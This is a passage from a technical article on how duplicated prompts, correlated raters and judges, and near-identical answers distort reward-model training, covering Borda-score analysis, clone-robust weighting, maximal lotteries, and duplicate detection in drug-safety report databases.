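While Liu and colleagues were writing their 2024 paper, the RewardBench team told them that about 5,000 of their training prompts might overlap with RewardBench's. All of these came from one part of Magpie that the language model Llama 3.1 405B had generated. The RewardBench team suspected that Llama had been trained on the prompts and reproduced them. If so, the duplicates entered the dataset without anyone copying them directly.

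A script that looks for shared runs of seven or more words found 5,402 matching prompts in the Skywork data. It also found 2,394 in Nectar, another popular dataset, and 15,349 in Preference 700K, a pool of about 700,000 pairs that many developers have used. Several of the top reward models on RewardBench's leaderboard were trained on these datasets, so the problem affected more than one team.

Liu and colleagues removed the matching pairs from the affected part of Magpie and retrained their two reward models. The average score rose from 92.5 to 93.1 for the smaller model and from 93.8 to 94.3 for the larger one, whereas it should have fallen if the overlap had inflated the scores. Six of the eight category scores also rose, the exceptions being ordinary chat for the smaller model and difficult chat for the larger one. Removing the remaining matches, 445 prompts in other sources, made almost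 no further difference.

Their explanation is that the removed pairs shared prompts with RewardBench but were labeled by different standards, so training on them pulled the model away from the answers that RewardBench counts as right. They did not check this pair by pair. Retraining also relied on a small validation set to determine when to stop, so removing the pairs may not have been the only difference.

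The 2025 paper provides a broader comparison, because it lists scores for the old and new versions of both models on seven benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Smaller model, before | After removal | Larger model, before | After removal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RewardBench | 92.5 | 93.1 | 93.8 | 94.3 |
| RewardBench 2 | 73.1 | 71.8 | 75.8 | 75.3 |
| RM-Bench | 71.8 | 64.7 | 68.5 | 67.6 |
| RMB | 69.2 | 66.6 | 69.5 | 69.4 |
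| PPE Preference | 62.1 | 62.2 | 60.3 | 63.6 |
| PPE Correctness | 60.3 | 62.5 | 60.1 | 61.9 |
| JudgeBench | 62.0 | 62.9 | 65.2 | 66.5 |
| Average | 70.1 | 69.1 | 70.5 | 71.2 |

On average the smaller model got slightly worse and the larger one slightly better, so the gain on RewardBench doesn't show that removal improved the models in general. On each benchmark, however, the two models' scores moved in the same direction. Some of the changes are tiny, but the pattern suggests that the removed pairs reflected particular preferences, which raise scores on some benchmarks and lower them on others.

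### A few raters, many labels

Labels can be correlated even when every prompt and answer is unique, because each labeler supplies many labels. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors for InstructGPT, and the reward-model dataset had 33,000 training prompts. If the contractors had shared these equally, each would have ranked the answers to about 825 prompts.

Suppose that rankings by the same person have a correlation of 0.05 on a general question, such as how much people prefer long answers to short ones. The design effect is then 1 + 824 × 0.05, or about 42, so the 33,000 rankings carry as much information on this question as about 780 independent ones. More rankings from the same 40 people could never raise that number above 800. The loss of information should be smaller on narrower questions, such as which of two recipes is clearer, because a rater's lasting tastes matter less.

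Ouyang and colleagues measured part of this effect. They divided their raters into five groups and trained reward models on the labels of four groups at a time. The models predicted the preferences of raters in the training groups with 72.4% accuracy and those of raters in the excluded group with 69.6% accuracy. Guessing would score 50%, so the models' advantage over guessing was about an eighth smaller for new raters.

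That is a modest loss, but all five groups had passed the same screening test, which selected for sensitivity to harmful content, among other things. The comparison can't reveal a preference that all five groups share because of the screening. Raters who had not taken the test liked InstructGPT's answers about as much as the original raters did, but these raters were hired through the same two platforms as the original ones.

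Adding raters helps only if their errors tend to cancel out. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that many ratings don't reflect a stable preference, because people who have no opinion still have to give an answer. They looked for raters who answered inconsistently in two public datasets and found that the inconsistency leaned in a particular direction instead of averaging out. Dropping the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by 13 points on a 100-point scale.

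Dropping any group of raters would reverse some close verdicts, so part of the 18.6% may be due to chance. The direction of the errors matters more for reward models, because a model trained on thousands of such ratings will learn their bias as though it were a preference.

Consistency checks also miss some shared errors. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of the word "helpful", which one rater may take to mean informative and another emotionally supportive. A rater who always reads it the first way will pass every consistency check, even when asked to repeat the task. If that rater supplies a large share of the labels, the reward model learns one reading of the instructions.

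### One judge for most of a dataset

When a language model or reward model supplies the labels, there may be only one rater. In the 2024 Skywork data, one reward model, ArmoRM, chose the preferred answer in 59,539 of the 81,973 pairs, or 73%. GPT-4 labelled another 10%, and people labelled the remaining 17%.

Liu and colleagues noticed that ArmoRM often gave higher scores to answers from a small Llama model than to answers from much larger ones. They attributed this to bias in ArmoRM. To restore the expected order when selecting pairs, they subtracted 0.1 from the small model's scores and 0.05 from those of one of the larger models. They could see this error because they had a firm expectation about which models were better. An error that didn't contradict their expectations would have stayed in the data, and collecting more labels from ArmoRM would have repeated it.

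A judge can also be trained on another judge's ratings. Liu and colleagues (2025) report that ArmoRM was trained on Preference 700K, which includes UltraFeedback. GPT-4's ratings of UltraFeedback therefore influenced the scores that ArmoRM later gave to Magpie. Anyone who combines Magpie with UltraFeedback counts some of GPT-4's preferences twice, even if the two datasets share no text. This is the newspaper problem from Enke and Zimmermann's experiment, and a program that compares texts cannot detect it.

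FsfairX, the reward model that Djuhera and colleagues used as an independent check on labels, was also trained on Preference 700K, which contains two of the five datasets, UltraFeedback and HelpSteer. It may therefore have trained on some of the labels it was checking, in which case the agreement of 70% to 80% is inflated. The researchers report similar results with a second reward model, but that helps only if the second model was trained on different data.

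Reward models have become similar to one another for related reasons. Of the top 20 on RewardBench in 2025, 16 shared a base model or had very similar training data. Averaging the scores of several leading reward models would therefore often mean counting the same source several times.

### How many votes a panel of models is worth

A panel can replace a single judge, but the nine models Kohli tested were together equivalent to only about 2.2 independent votes, as described earlier. On two other sets of questions, the panel was equivalent to 2.4 and 2.5 votes, and the best single judge beat the panel's majority vote both times, by 84.2% to 77.7% and by 91.2% to 88.7%.

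Five judges already provided 1.96 of the 2.2 votes, so the last four added very little. Kohli also tried other ways of combining the verdicts, including giving more accurate judges more weight and using an established method for estimating each judge's error rate. Even with access to the correct answers, these methods closed at most 11% of the gap between the real panel and an independent one.

Human annotators also share errors, but less so. Kohli's estimates for them on the three sets of sentence questions were 5.8, 4.8 and 4.0 votes. Kohli also cites a comparison of more than 350 language models by Kim and colleagues (2025), which found that on some benchmarks the models agreed on wrong answers 60% of the time.

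A larger panel produced a similar estimate on a different task. *SynthAVE* (2026) describes 21 judges, made by combining several language models with different prompts, that checked whether online product descriptions were correct. The panel was worth about 2.6 independent votes, which implies an average correlation of about 0.35 between the judges' errors. Changing the prompt made less difference than changing the model family.

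Unlike Kohli's panel, this one did better than any of its members, and it agreed with the reference labels 95% of the time. An expert reviewed 100 of its unanimous verdicts and found no errors, whereas Kohli's judges were wrong on 9.1% of the questions where they all agreed. The main reason is probably that the tasks differ. People often disagree about what one sentence implies about another, but there is a fairly definite answer to whether a listing gives the right colour for a washing machine.

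The effective number of votes measures how much the judges' mistakes overlap, not how often they make them. Judges who rarely make mistakes can produce good labels even if they all make the same ones. The 95% figure may be too high, because people directly reviewed only the cases where the panel disagreed with the original label. The other 89% of labels were accepted because the panel agreed with them. Finding no errors in a sample of 100 is also compatible with a true error rate of up to about 3%.

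If a developer records nine judges' choices about the same pair of responses separately, the reward model's training gives that pair nine times the weight of a pair with one label. Yet the nine choices provide only about as much evidence as two independent votes. Recording the majority choice once avoids the extra weight, but it doesn't remove mistakes that most of the judges share.

The second Skywork project had a group of language models check preference pairs, then combined multiple verdicts from each model as well as verdicts from different models. Selecting data this way raised the reward model's average score by only 0.1 points, while human selection raised it by 2.3. Liu and colleagues suggest that the judges were not good enough, but they did not measure how much the judges' errors overlapped. Newer judges might do better.

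### What experiments have isolated

Few experiments have isolated these effects. OpenAI's comparison of shuffled and grouped rankings is the most direct experiment on repetition, but it changed the weight given to each comparison as well as the batching. OpenAI's comparison across five groups of raters does isolate the effect of moving to new raters within a screened workforce. The Skywork team's comparison of human and automatic selection isolates the effect of who does the checking. Studies have applied deduplication only together with other changes, and the studies of judge panels measured shared errors but did not train a reward model on the verdicts.

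None of this work varies the duplication rate alone, and possibly no published experiment does. A researcher could easily run one by training one reward model with a random tenth of the pairs copied ten times, and another with the same number of pairs copied from a single rater or source, keeping the total number of training steps fixed. Random copying should mostly reduce precision, while copying from one rater or source should also shift the scores toward the preferences of that rater or source.

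The choice of measurement would matter, because the usual one, accuracy, can barely change while the gaps between a reward model's scores shrink. Accuracy is the share of pairs in which the model ranks the preferred answer higher. Lin and colleagues trained 60 reward models on the same 99,926 pairs and varied how confident each label was. With the standard loss, the average score gap was 90% of the gap in a model trained on plain yes-or-no labels. When they shuffled the same confidence levels among different pairs, the gap fell to 82%. Accuracy stayed within one percentage point throughout.

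The copied vote at the start of this section would be just as hard to detect. Reward models with gaps of ln 2 and ln 7 both rank A above B, so they have the same accuracy, even though at β = 2 the first multiplies A's odds by 4 and the second by 49.

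## Near-identical answers and the learned reward

Near-identical answers can distort a reward model even if every rater votes honestly and the dataset contains no copied records. If three of five candidate answers to a prompt are paraphrases of one another, each vote on them is still a real, separate judgment, but the scores the model learns depend partly on how many paraphrases there are.

Sets of near-identical answers arise whenever a developer samples one language model several times to get candidate answers. As Halpern and colleagues explain, the model's probability tends to concentrate on a few kinds of answer. Asked how to sleep better, a model might recommend a fixed bedtime in seven samples out of ten, with different wording, order or length each time. These seven answers are approximate clones, meaning candidates nearly identical in content. The model's tendencies and the developer's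 filtering determine how many clones there are, and the raters have no influence on the number.

### What the scores measure

In the 18th century, Jean-Charles de Borda proposed a voting rule that rewards candidates for every rival a voter ranks below them. An answer's *Borda score* is its average chance of beating an answer picked at random from the set. Halpern and colleagues show that Bradley–Terry training ranks answers in order of their Borda scores under two ideal conditions: the developer knows what share of raters prefers each answer in every pair, and the model can give each answer any score without affecting the others.

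The proof is short. Training looks for the scores with the lowest loss, and at the lowest point a tiny change in any one score leaves the loss flat. When the score r(y) of an answer y changes, the loss changes at a rate proportional to:

average over z of [σ(r(y) − r(z)) − P(y preferred to z)]

Here z is a random candidate, and P is the actual share of raters who prefer y to z. The function σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x)) is the Bradley–Terry formula, so the first term is the share that the model predicts. Setting the average to zero gives:

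Borda(y) = average over z of σ(r(y) − r(z))

Each answer's predicted average win rate therefore equals its actual one. The predicted rate is the same increasing function of r(y) for every answer, so an answer with a higher Borda score must also have a higher learned score.

The model gets the averages right but can get individual pairs wrong. Suppose 50% of raters rank three answers A, B, C from best to worst, 10% rank them A, C, B, and 40% rank them B, C, A. Then 60% prefer A to B, 60% prefer A to C, and 90% prefer B to C. An answer's Borda score is its average win rate against a random draw from the three answers, where drawing the answer itself counts as 0.5. B's score is (0.4 + 0.5 + 0.9) / 3 = 0.60, and A's is (0.5 + 0.6 + 0.6) / 3 = 0.567. The best-fitting scores put B ahead by 0.15, so the model predicts that B beats A 54% of the time, although 60% of the raters prefer A.

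Now suppose the developer's sample contains two more versions of B, and the raters have no preference among the three versions, so each beats the others half the time. A then leads by 0.58 to 0.56, though nobody has changed their mind. In the learned scores, B's lead of 0.15 becomes a lead of 0.09 for A, and policy training then magnifies whichever gap it receives. Clones of the other answers also matter:

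| Candidates | Borda score of A | Borda score of B | Leader |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A, B and C | 0.567 | 0.60 | B |
| One clone of B added | 0.575 | 0.575 | Tie |
| Two clones of B added | 0.58 | 0.56 | A |
| Two clones of A added | 0.54 | 0.52 | A |
| Two clones of C added | 0.58 | 0.72 | B |

Cloning either A or B helps A because it reduces C's share of the candidates. B's main strength is that it beats C 90% of the time, and this counts for less when C is rare. If versions of C make up a share c of the candidates, A's Borda score minus B's is 0.1 − 0.4c, whatever the mix of A and B. A therefore leads whenever C makes up less than a quarter of the candidates.

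Neither order is plainly wrong. A majority prefers A to each other answer, but 40% of raters rank it last, and 90% rank B first or second. Halpern and colleagues describe Borda's rule as favouring broad acceptability. A developer could reasonably want either kind of winner, but the number of paraphrases in a sample is a poor reason to switch between them.

The direction of the effect also depends on how raters treat the paraphrases. *Obvious Independence of Clones* (2022) proves that when every voter ranks clones just below the original, adding enough clones of the loser can reverse any Borda win of one candidate over another, as long as at least one voter prefers the loser. In the example above, if all raters find the two extra versions of B slightly worse than the original, the original beats them every time and leads A by 0.76 to 0.58. A developer could therefore raise an answer's score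 by adding clumsy paraphrases of it, or lower the score by adding good ones.

### Independence of clones

Voting theorists have studied this problem since 1987, when Nicolaus Tideman proposed *independence of clones*. Two candidates are perfect clones if every voter ranks them next to each other. A voting rule is independent of clones if removing one clone never changes the winner, except that the other clone may win in its place.

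Plurality voting, the usual way of electing politicians, fails the test of independence of clones badly. *Obvious Independence of Clones* gives an example with 100 voters, 62 of whom prefer a to b. If a clone of a enters the race and the 62 split 28 to 34 between the two, b wins with 38 first-place votes. Some other rules pass the test, including instant-runoff voting, which repeatedly eliminates the candidate with the fewest first-place votes. Borda's rule fails it, and under ideal conditions Bradley–Terry training has the same weakness.

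Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, adapted the test to reward models. They represent each answer as a point in space, with similar answers close together. A training method is *robust to approximate clones* if, for any set of answers and any tolerance δ, there is some distance ε such that whenever a new answer is added within ε of an existing one, the two receive scores within δ of each other and no existing answer's score changes by more than δ. This is stricter than Tideman's test because all the scores must stay nearly the same, not just the winner.

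The definition compares datasets whose recorded win rates match those of the whole population. With a small sample, votes on a near-copy can help average out chance, so a change in the scores could be an improvement.

Procaccia and colleagues prove that the standard method, regularised maximum likelihood, is not robust in this sense. The method minimises the Bradley–Terry loss plus a penalty of (λ/2) × r² for each score r, which keeps the scores finite and doesn't change their order. The proof uses three answers and three groups of raters, making up 40%, 30% and 30% of the population. The first answer initially leads the second by 0.53 to 0.50 in Borda score. Adding an exact copy of the third answer puts the second ahead by 0.535 to 0.51. Because an exact copy is at distance zero, no distance ε is small enough to guarantee that adding a clone preserves the order.

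Merging the data for identical answers would solve that example, but it would not make the method robust in general, because a nearly identical paraphrase would still count as a new candidate.

### Weighting answers by the space around them

The solution that Procaccia and colleagues propose keeps every answer but gives less weight to those in crowded regions. Each comparison counts in proportion to the product of its two answers' weights:

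Loss = −Σ w(x) × w(y) × P(x preferred to y) × log σ(r(x) − r(y)) + (λ/2) Σ w(x) × r(x)²

An answer's weight is the share of the whole space that lies closer to it than to any other answer. Drawing the boundaries between these regions produces a *Voronoi diagram*, much like a map that assigns every house to its nearest school. In their example the space is a square with sides of length 1, with answers at three of its corners. They then add a clone close to the top-right corner:

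| Position of answer | Weight before | Weight after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bottom left (0, 0) | 0.375 | 0.340 |
| Bottom right (1, 0) | 0.250 | 0.240 |
| Top right (1, 1) | 0.375 | 0.025 |
| Clone (0.9, 1) | | 0.395 |

Cloning the top-right answer raises its total weight, including the clone's, from 0.375 to 0.42. Without weighting, its share would have risen from a third to a half.

Training with these weights ranks answers by a weighted Borda score, in which beating a low-weight answer counts for less. In the earlier example, suppose A and C each have a weight of 1/3 and the three versions of B have 1/9 each. B's score is then 0.4 × 1/3 + 0.5 × 3/9 + 0.9 × 1/3 = 0.60, and A's is again 0.567, so the original ranking returns. The three versions needn't have equal weights, because they all have the same win rates and only their total weight affects the scores.

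Procaccia and colleagues prove that the weighted method is robust to approximate clones, provided that each rater's opinion changes only gradually across the space. They show that adding a clone changes the scores by at most an amount proportional to the square root of its distance from the original. Halving this limit therefore requires a clone four times as close.

Berriaud and Wattenhofer (2025), in *Clone-Robust Weights in Metric Spaces*, criticise the weights themselves because close neighbours can receive very different ones. In the top-right corner, for example, the clone has about 16 times the weight of the original. The original's weight shrinks toward zero as the clone slides along the edge toward the corner, then jumps to 0.19 when the two points coincide and split the region evenly.

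This doesn't contradict the theorem, which assumes accurate win rates for every pair. With few votes per answer, though, the method would nearly ignore the votes on the original and rely on the votes on its clone. Berriaud and Wattenhofer warn that an attacker could position near-copies to take almost all the weight from genuine entries.

Their alternative is to draw a ball of fixed radius around each answer. Every point inside the balls carries the same weight, which is divided equally among the answers whose balls contain it. With a radius of 0.3, the top-right answer and its clone each get 0.19 of the total weight, and the other two corners get 0.31 each. This split is fairer, but someone has to choose the radius. With a radius below 0.05, the two balls wouldn't overlap, and the clone would count in full.

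### The "Describe Paris" case study

Procaccia and colleagues tested their method on answers to one prompt, "Describe Paris". OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini wrote descriptions that focused on food, art or romance. The same model also acted as the raters, following instructions that gave it one of three tastes:

| Share of simulated raters | Favourite topic | Second | Least favourite |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
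| 40% | Romance | Art | Food |
| 30% | Food | Romance | Art |
| 30% | Art | Food | Romance |

Both datasets had 1,000 comparisons between descriptions on randomly chosen topics. The second added restaurants to a list of topics that already included food, which raised the expected share of descriptions about eating from a third to a half. Nearly every description was a new text, so the second dataset didn't contain copies in the ordinary sense.

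If the raters treat restaurants exactly like food, the Borda scores predict the result. In the first dataset, romance should lead art by 0.533 to 0.50. In the second, art should lead by 0.55 to 0.50, because art beats food 70% of the time while romance beats it only 40% of the time. The researchers trained small neural networks on each dataset and averaged the results of 20 runs. Under standard training, the topic with the highest average score changed from romance to art, as predicted. Under weighted training, the average scores stayed roughly the same, and romance still scored highest.

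The experiment shows that the failure can occur in neural networks trained on real text, where each answer appears in about one comparison, but not how often it does. The raters' tastes follow the same pattern, in the same proportions, as those of the population used to prove that standard training can fail. Procaccia and colleagues call the study a specific instance and don't conclude anything about how common clones are. They add that ordinary answers to "Describe Paris" might not divide so sharply by topic.

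They also argue, perhaps a little too confidently, that the datasets are too large for chance alone to explain the change. If the simulated raters followed their instructions exactly, the random choice of raters would give romance's initial lead of 0.033 a standard error of about 0.025. The predicted swing from romance to art is about two standard errors. The result is probably real, especially since the theory predicts it, but several new pairs of datasets would have settled whether it is.

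Near-identical answers can affect the learned reward even when a dataset has only one pair per prompt, as real preference datasets often do, because a reward model learns from many similar prompts at once. If most sampled answers are bulleted lists, a plain paragraph will usually be compared with a list, and its score will mostly reflect how often raters prefer it to lists. Two developers with identical raters could therefore train different reward models because their language models tend to produce different kinds of answers.

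### The choice of distance

A developer who uses the weights must choose how to measure similarity instead of deciding which answers are duplicates. Halpern and colleagues point out that the theorem's guarantee holds only for a given *embedding* (a way of turning texts into points), distance and space.

These choices can decide the winner. With A, B and C from the earlier example at the three corners of the square, A leads B if C's weight is below 0.25. If C is at the bottom right, its weight is exactly 0.25, so A and B tie. If C is at the bottom left, its weight is 0.375 and B leads by 0.05. The raters and answers are the same in both arrangements. The weights limit the effect of adding a clone, but they make the result depend on where the embedding puts each answer.

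An embedding can also place texts with opposite meanings close together. "It is safe to take these two medicines together" differs from "It is not safe to take these two medicines together" by one word. If the embedding treats the two sentences as near-copies, the method will give less weight to comparisons that involve either one, including the comparison between them, which matters most. Placing them close together would also break the theorem's assumption that opinions change gradually across the space.

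The weighted loss proposed by Procaccia and colleagues gives isolated answers extra weight, whether they are original or nonsense. They show that this loss approximates the loss from a dataset that covers the whole space of answers evenly, which would include many answers that no language model would give. Borda scores based on the model's actual output at least measure how an answer compares with what users would otherwise see.

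The case study described each text with up to 1,500 numbers, and nobody can calculate exact Voronoi regions in that many dimensions. Procaccia and colleagues instead picked 100,000 random points in a 1,500-dimensional cube and counted how many were closest to each description. With about 2,000 descriptions in a dataset, each received only about 50 points on average.

Most of these points would also have been far from any real description. OpenAI's embeddings all have length 1, so no two descriptions can be more than 2 units apart, but a random point in such a cube is typically at least 11 units from every description. Small differences among the descriptions would therefore decide which was nearest. Procaccia and colleagues acknowledge that the cube may contain many unreasonable answers. They repeated the test with a space closer to the real descriptions, and romance still came first in both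 datasets. They don't report the total weight given to the food and restaurant descriptions, which would have shown directly whether the weights offset the extra descriptions.

Ball-based weights are hard to calculate too. Berriaud and Wattenhofer expect that no fast exact method exists, and they give a formula for how many random points are enough to guarantee a good estimate. For 2,000 answers, the average weight is 0.0005. Guaranteeing with 95% confidence that every estimate is within 0.0001 of the true weight would take about two quadrillion points per answer. This is a worst-case figure. They also describe methods that need less computation, but the simplest method can't give a useful guarantee even for a small preference dataset.

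### When scores cannot move freely

The weighting theorem also assumes that each answer can be scored independently, but in a real reward model, changing one answer's score also changes the scores of others. Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) explain in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* how near-copies can then lead a model to contradict a preference that everyone shares.

In the simplest version, each answer has two features and the reward is a weighted sum of them. The three answers have feature values (2, 1), (1, 1) and (0, 0). Two-thirds of the raters care equally about both features and want more of each, so they like the first answer best. The other third want as little of the first feature as possible, so they like the last answer best. The best-fitting reward ranks the answers as the majority does and depends only on the first feature.

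Adding a near-copy of every answer hardly changes the best fit, because each of the earlier comparisons then appears in four almost identical versions. Suppose the copies of the first two answers lie almost exactly on the originals, while the copy of the last answer is at (−0.01, 0.02). Both groups prefer this copy to its original, the majority because they gain more from the second feature than they lose from the first, and the minority because they like having less of the first. But the reward still depends almost entirely on the first feature, so it ranks the copy below the original. Their comparison doesn't correct this because the two answers are so close together that it has almost no influence on the fit.

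The damage is small if the two answers really are interchangeable, but greater if a small difference in features represents an important correction. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that more flexible rewards, including polynomials of any fixed degree and certain small neural networks, can also violate unanimous preferences. Their proofs don't cover reward models the size of a language model. They do show how to guarantee that the reward respects unanimity in an idealised linear setting, where comparisons point evenly in all directions and the two answers are the same distance apart in every pair. They take this as a reason to choose comparisons more carefully.

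Stable scores can also be wrong. Procaccia and colleagues prove that pairwise votes alone cannot always reveal the average reward of a mixed population. If every rater values B above A by 0.69, they will choose A a third of the time. A population will also choose A a third of the time if half its raters value B above A by 4.6 and the other half value B below A by 0.65, but its average gain from B is nearly three times as large. Weighting the answers differently cannot distinguish the two populations.

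### Choosing a lottery instead of a ranking

Another approach, the *maximal lottery*, assigns each answer a probability instead of a score. The probabilities are chosen so that an answer picked by this lottery has at least an even chance of being preferred to one picked by any other lottery. If a majority prefers one answer to each of the others, that answer gets a probability of 100%. In the example with A, B and C, the lottery therefore always picks A, however many exact clones of B there are.

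The raters in the Paris study have no such favourite, because 70% prefer romance to art, 70% prefer art to food and 60% prefer food to romance. The maximal lottery picks romance 40% of the time, food 40% and art 20%. If restaurants are an exact clone of food, the lottery splits food's 40% between the two and leaves the other probabilities unchanged, without needing an embedding or radius.

Developers can apply this idea through *Nash learning from human feedback*, which trains a language model to give answers that do well against any rival model's. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) explains that this method implements maximal lotteries, whereas standard training picks the answer with the highest Borda score. In practice, developers penalise the model for moving away from its starting point, so the result isn't a pure maximal lottery.

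Halpern and colleagues point out that approximate clones can change the lottery, however close they are. If 51% of raters prefer A to B, A gets 100% of the probability. If a paraphrase of B is then added, and 51% prefer it to A while 51% prefer the original B to it, each of the three answers gets one-third. The same happens if every 51% becomes 50.001%, because the lottery depends on the relative sizes of the majorities. In the Paris population, where the majorities are large, adding a close enough copy of a food answer would leave the two answers' combined probability near 40%. Maximal lotteries are therefore fragile mainly when raters are almost evenly split.

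Other voting rules have similar limits. *Independence of Approximate Clones* (Delemazure, 2026) studies three rules that withstand perfect clones, including instant-runoff voting. One measure of how far two candidates are from being perfect clones is the share of voters who don't rank them next to each other. With four or more candidates, none of the three rules withstands near-clones in every election, however small that share is.

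Results from real votes were more encouraging. Delemazure examined Scottish local elections, the votes of small experimental juries and judges' rankings in figure skating. Approximate clones were common in some of these settings. The closer two candidates were to being perfect clones, the less often removing one changed the winner, especially under the rules that withstand perfect clones. A rule that can fail in theory may therefore still work well on most real votes. However, these datasets have few candidates and complete or nearly complete rankings, unlike a reward model's training data.

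No comparable test seems to exist for reward models. The June 2026 survey by Halpern and colleagues, whose co-authors include the three researchers who developed the weighted method, describes the theorem but cites no later experiment with real raters or a full-sized preference dataset. Researchers could run one by adding paraphrases of some answers to a dataset with many answers per prompt, then checking whether weighting keeps the scores stable without making them worse at predicting new raters' choices.

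## How duplicates are found

Software has to work out which reports belong together before anyone can delete duplicates or give them less weight. This is hard because there are so many possible pairs. VigiBase's 44 million reports form about 970 trillion pairs, nearly all of which describe unrelated patients.

Most programs choose candidate pairs, score how similar each pair is, flag the pairs that score above a threshold, and group the flagged pairs into clusters. Two measures of their accuracy are *precision*, the share of flagged pairs that are true duplicates, and *recall*, the share of true duplicates that the program flags. Raising the threshold usually improves precision and lowers recall.

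### Choosing which pairs to compare

The first step, called *blocking*, discards pairs of reports that have almost no chance of matching. vigiMatch, the program that screens VigiBase, compares two reports only if they share at least one drug and at least one broad class of adverse event, such as heart disorders. Barrett, Erlanson and colleagues applied this rule to 100 million random pairs while training a new version of the program (*A Scalable Predictive Modeling Approach to Duplicate Detection in Pharmacovigilance*, 2026). The rule left about 2.4 million pairs of drug reports and 6.2 million pairs involving a vaccine.

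A blocking rule has to be loose because reports about the same patient often differ. In the FDA sample described earlier, most sets of duplicates disagreed on the adverse event codes, so a rule that required those codes to match fully would miss most duplicates. Pavani, Aluri and colleagues (2026), in *Entity Resolution in Practice*, point out that no later step can recover a pair that blocking misses. In a music catalogue they tested, one search method missed 67 true pairs, and running several versions of it recovered only 11 of them. They recommend combining different kinds of search, such as one for similar text and one for identical ID numbers.

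vigiMatch gets through about a billion pairs a second on one large rented server. At that speed, it would need about 11 days to check every pair in VigiBase, but it can compare a single new report with all the existing ones in about a twentieth of a second.

### Scoring agreement between structured records

Drug-safety reports consist largely of coded fields, such as age, sex, drugs and adverse events. The standard way to compare such records is *probabilistic record linkage*, which the statisticians Ivan Fellegi and Alan Sunter set out in 1969. For each field, it compares how likely the observed agreement or disagreement would be under two assumptions:

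Weight = log [ P(observation, if both reports describe one case) / P(observation, if the cases are unrelated) ]

Suppose the recorded sex matches in 95% of true duplicates and in 50% of unrelated pairs. A match then multiplies the odds that a pair is a duplicate by 1.9 (95% / 50%), and a mismatch multiplies them by 0.1 (5% / 50%). If the fields are independent, their ratios multiply, so adding the logarithms of the ratios gives a total score for the pair.

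For drugs, the ratio also depends on which drug the reports share. If a drug appears in a fraction p of all reports, two unrelated reports both list it with probability p². Two complete reports of the same case both list it with probability p, because if one does, so does the other. The ratio is therefore p/p², or 1/p. A shared painkiller that appears in one report in 50 multiplies the odds by 50, while a shared drug that appears in one in 100,000 multiplies them by 100,000.

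vigiMatch uses a refinement of this idea called the *hit-miss model*, which allows for recording errors. It gives more credit for rarer matches, but its penalty for a mismatch doesn't depend on how rare the drug is. Mismatched adverse events cost less than mismatched drugs, because two people can easily code the same symptom differently. A field that is blank in either report adds nothing to the score.

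The score has to be very high before a match becomes likely, because so few pairs are duplicates. The new vigiMatch found 2.63 true duplicates per billion random pairs of drug reports, which implies starting odds of about 1 to 380 million (slightly better in reality, since the program misses some duplicates). Suppose two reports agree on sex, age, onset date and one drug:

| Evidence | Shared drug is a common painkiller | Shared drug is very rare |
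| --- | --- | --- |
| Same sex | × 1.9 | × 1.9 |
| Same age | × 60 | × 60 |
| Same onset date | × 2,000 | × 2,000 |
| Same drug | × 50 | × 100,000 |
| Combined | × 11 million | × 23 billion |
| Chance that the pair is a duplicate | 3% | 98% |

The ratios are invented, but they show how two pairs of reports can appear to match equally well when only one pair should be judged a duplicate. For the same reason, record linkage doesn't automatically flag identical reports. Two reports that contain only "woman, paracetamol, headache" match perfectly, but thousands of different patients would fit that description.

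Adding the logarithms can double-count evidence. If doctors usually prescribe two drugs together, two reports that share the first will probably share the second too, so the second match adds little evidence. vigiMatch therefore reduces the score when the shared drugs or adverse events tend to occur together.

### What changed in the new vigiMatch

The older, 2017 version of vigiMatch measured how rare a drug was worldwide. Suppose a malaria drug appears in one in 10,000 reports worldwide but in one in 20 in a country with a large treatment programme. If two reports from that country share the drug, the match should count for a factor of 20, but the older version would use a factor of about 10,000. It also raised the score of two reports from the same country, and raised it more when that country sent few reports, which in effect lowered the threshold there.

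The redesigned version uses each country's own rates for drugs and adverse events and no longer gives credit for a shared country. The older version compared only the onset date, but the new one compares all the dates it can find, including those in the written account, and gives partial credit for dates a few days apart.

Barrett and colleagues also replaced the program's simple addition of weights with two models, one for drugs and one for vaccines, trained on pairs that people had labelled as duplicates or non-duplicates. Each model is a linear *support vector machine*, which is trained to find the widest gap between the two groups. The score is still a weighted sum, so a reviewer can see which details led to a match.

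| | Older version, drugs | New version, drugs | New version, vaccines |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Precision | 41% | 54% | 92% |
| Recall across test sets | 24% to 53% | 40% to 86% | 80% to 85% |

The researchers measured precision by giving each model random pairs until it had flagged 100, which a doctor then checked. The rise in precision from 41% to 54% could be due to chance, because with samples this small the margin of error on the difference is about 14 points. The evidence for better recall is stronger, since the new drug model had higher recall on every test set and found more true duplicates per billion random pairs.

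A precision of 54% means that nearly half of the flagged pairs of drug reports are not duplicates, so deleting reports without checking the matches would remove many real cases. The search is still impressive, because the model made only 46 false matches in 20.5 billion comparisons, or about one in 450 million.

The recall figures come mostly from duplicates that regulators in the US, the UK, Spain and the Netherlands had already confirmed. They may overstate performance on duplicates that nobody has noticed, but they may also understate performance because some confirmed pairs contain too little information in VigiBase for even a person to recognise them. The doctor and a second researcher also disagreed about some of the flagged pairs they both labelled, with agreement of 0.67 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

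The most striking results come from three individual countries, which the researchers did not name:

| | African country A | African country B | European country |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reports in VigiBase | 19,042 | 4,363 | 1,004 |
| Left after removing the older version's duplicates | 13,363 | 3,503 | 976 |
| Left after removing the new version's duplicates | 18,756 | 4,243 | 987 |
| Sampled pairs correct, older version | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 | 8 of 15 |
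| Sampled pairs correct, new version | 6 of 15 | 13 of 15 | 6 of 15 |

In the first country, the older version would have removed 30% of all reports, and none of the 15 flagged pairs that the doctor checked was a duplicate. With such a small sample, the true precision could be as high as about 18%, but even then, most of the 5,679 reports it would have removed were probably from separate patients. Removing them could also hide a real signal, since the drugs the country uses most would lose the most reports.

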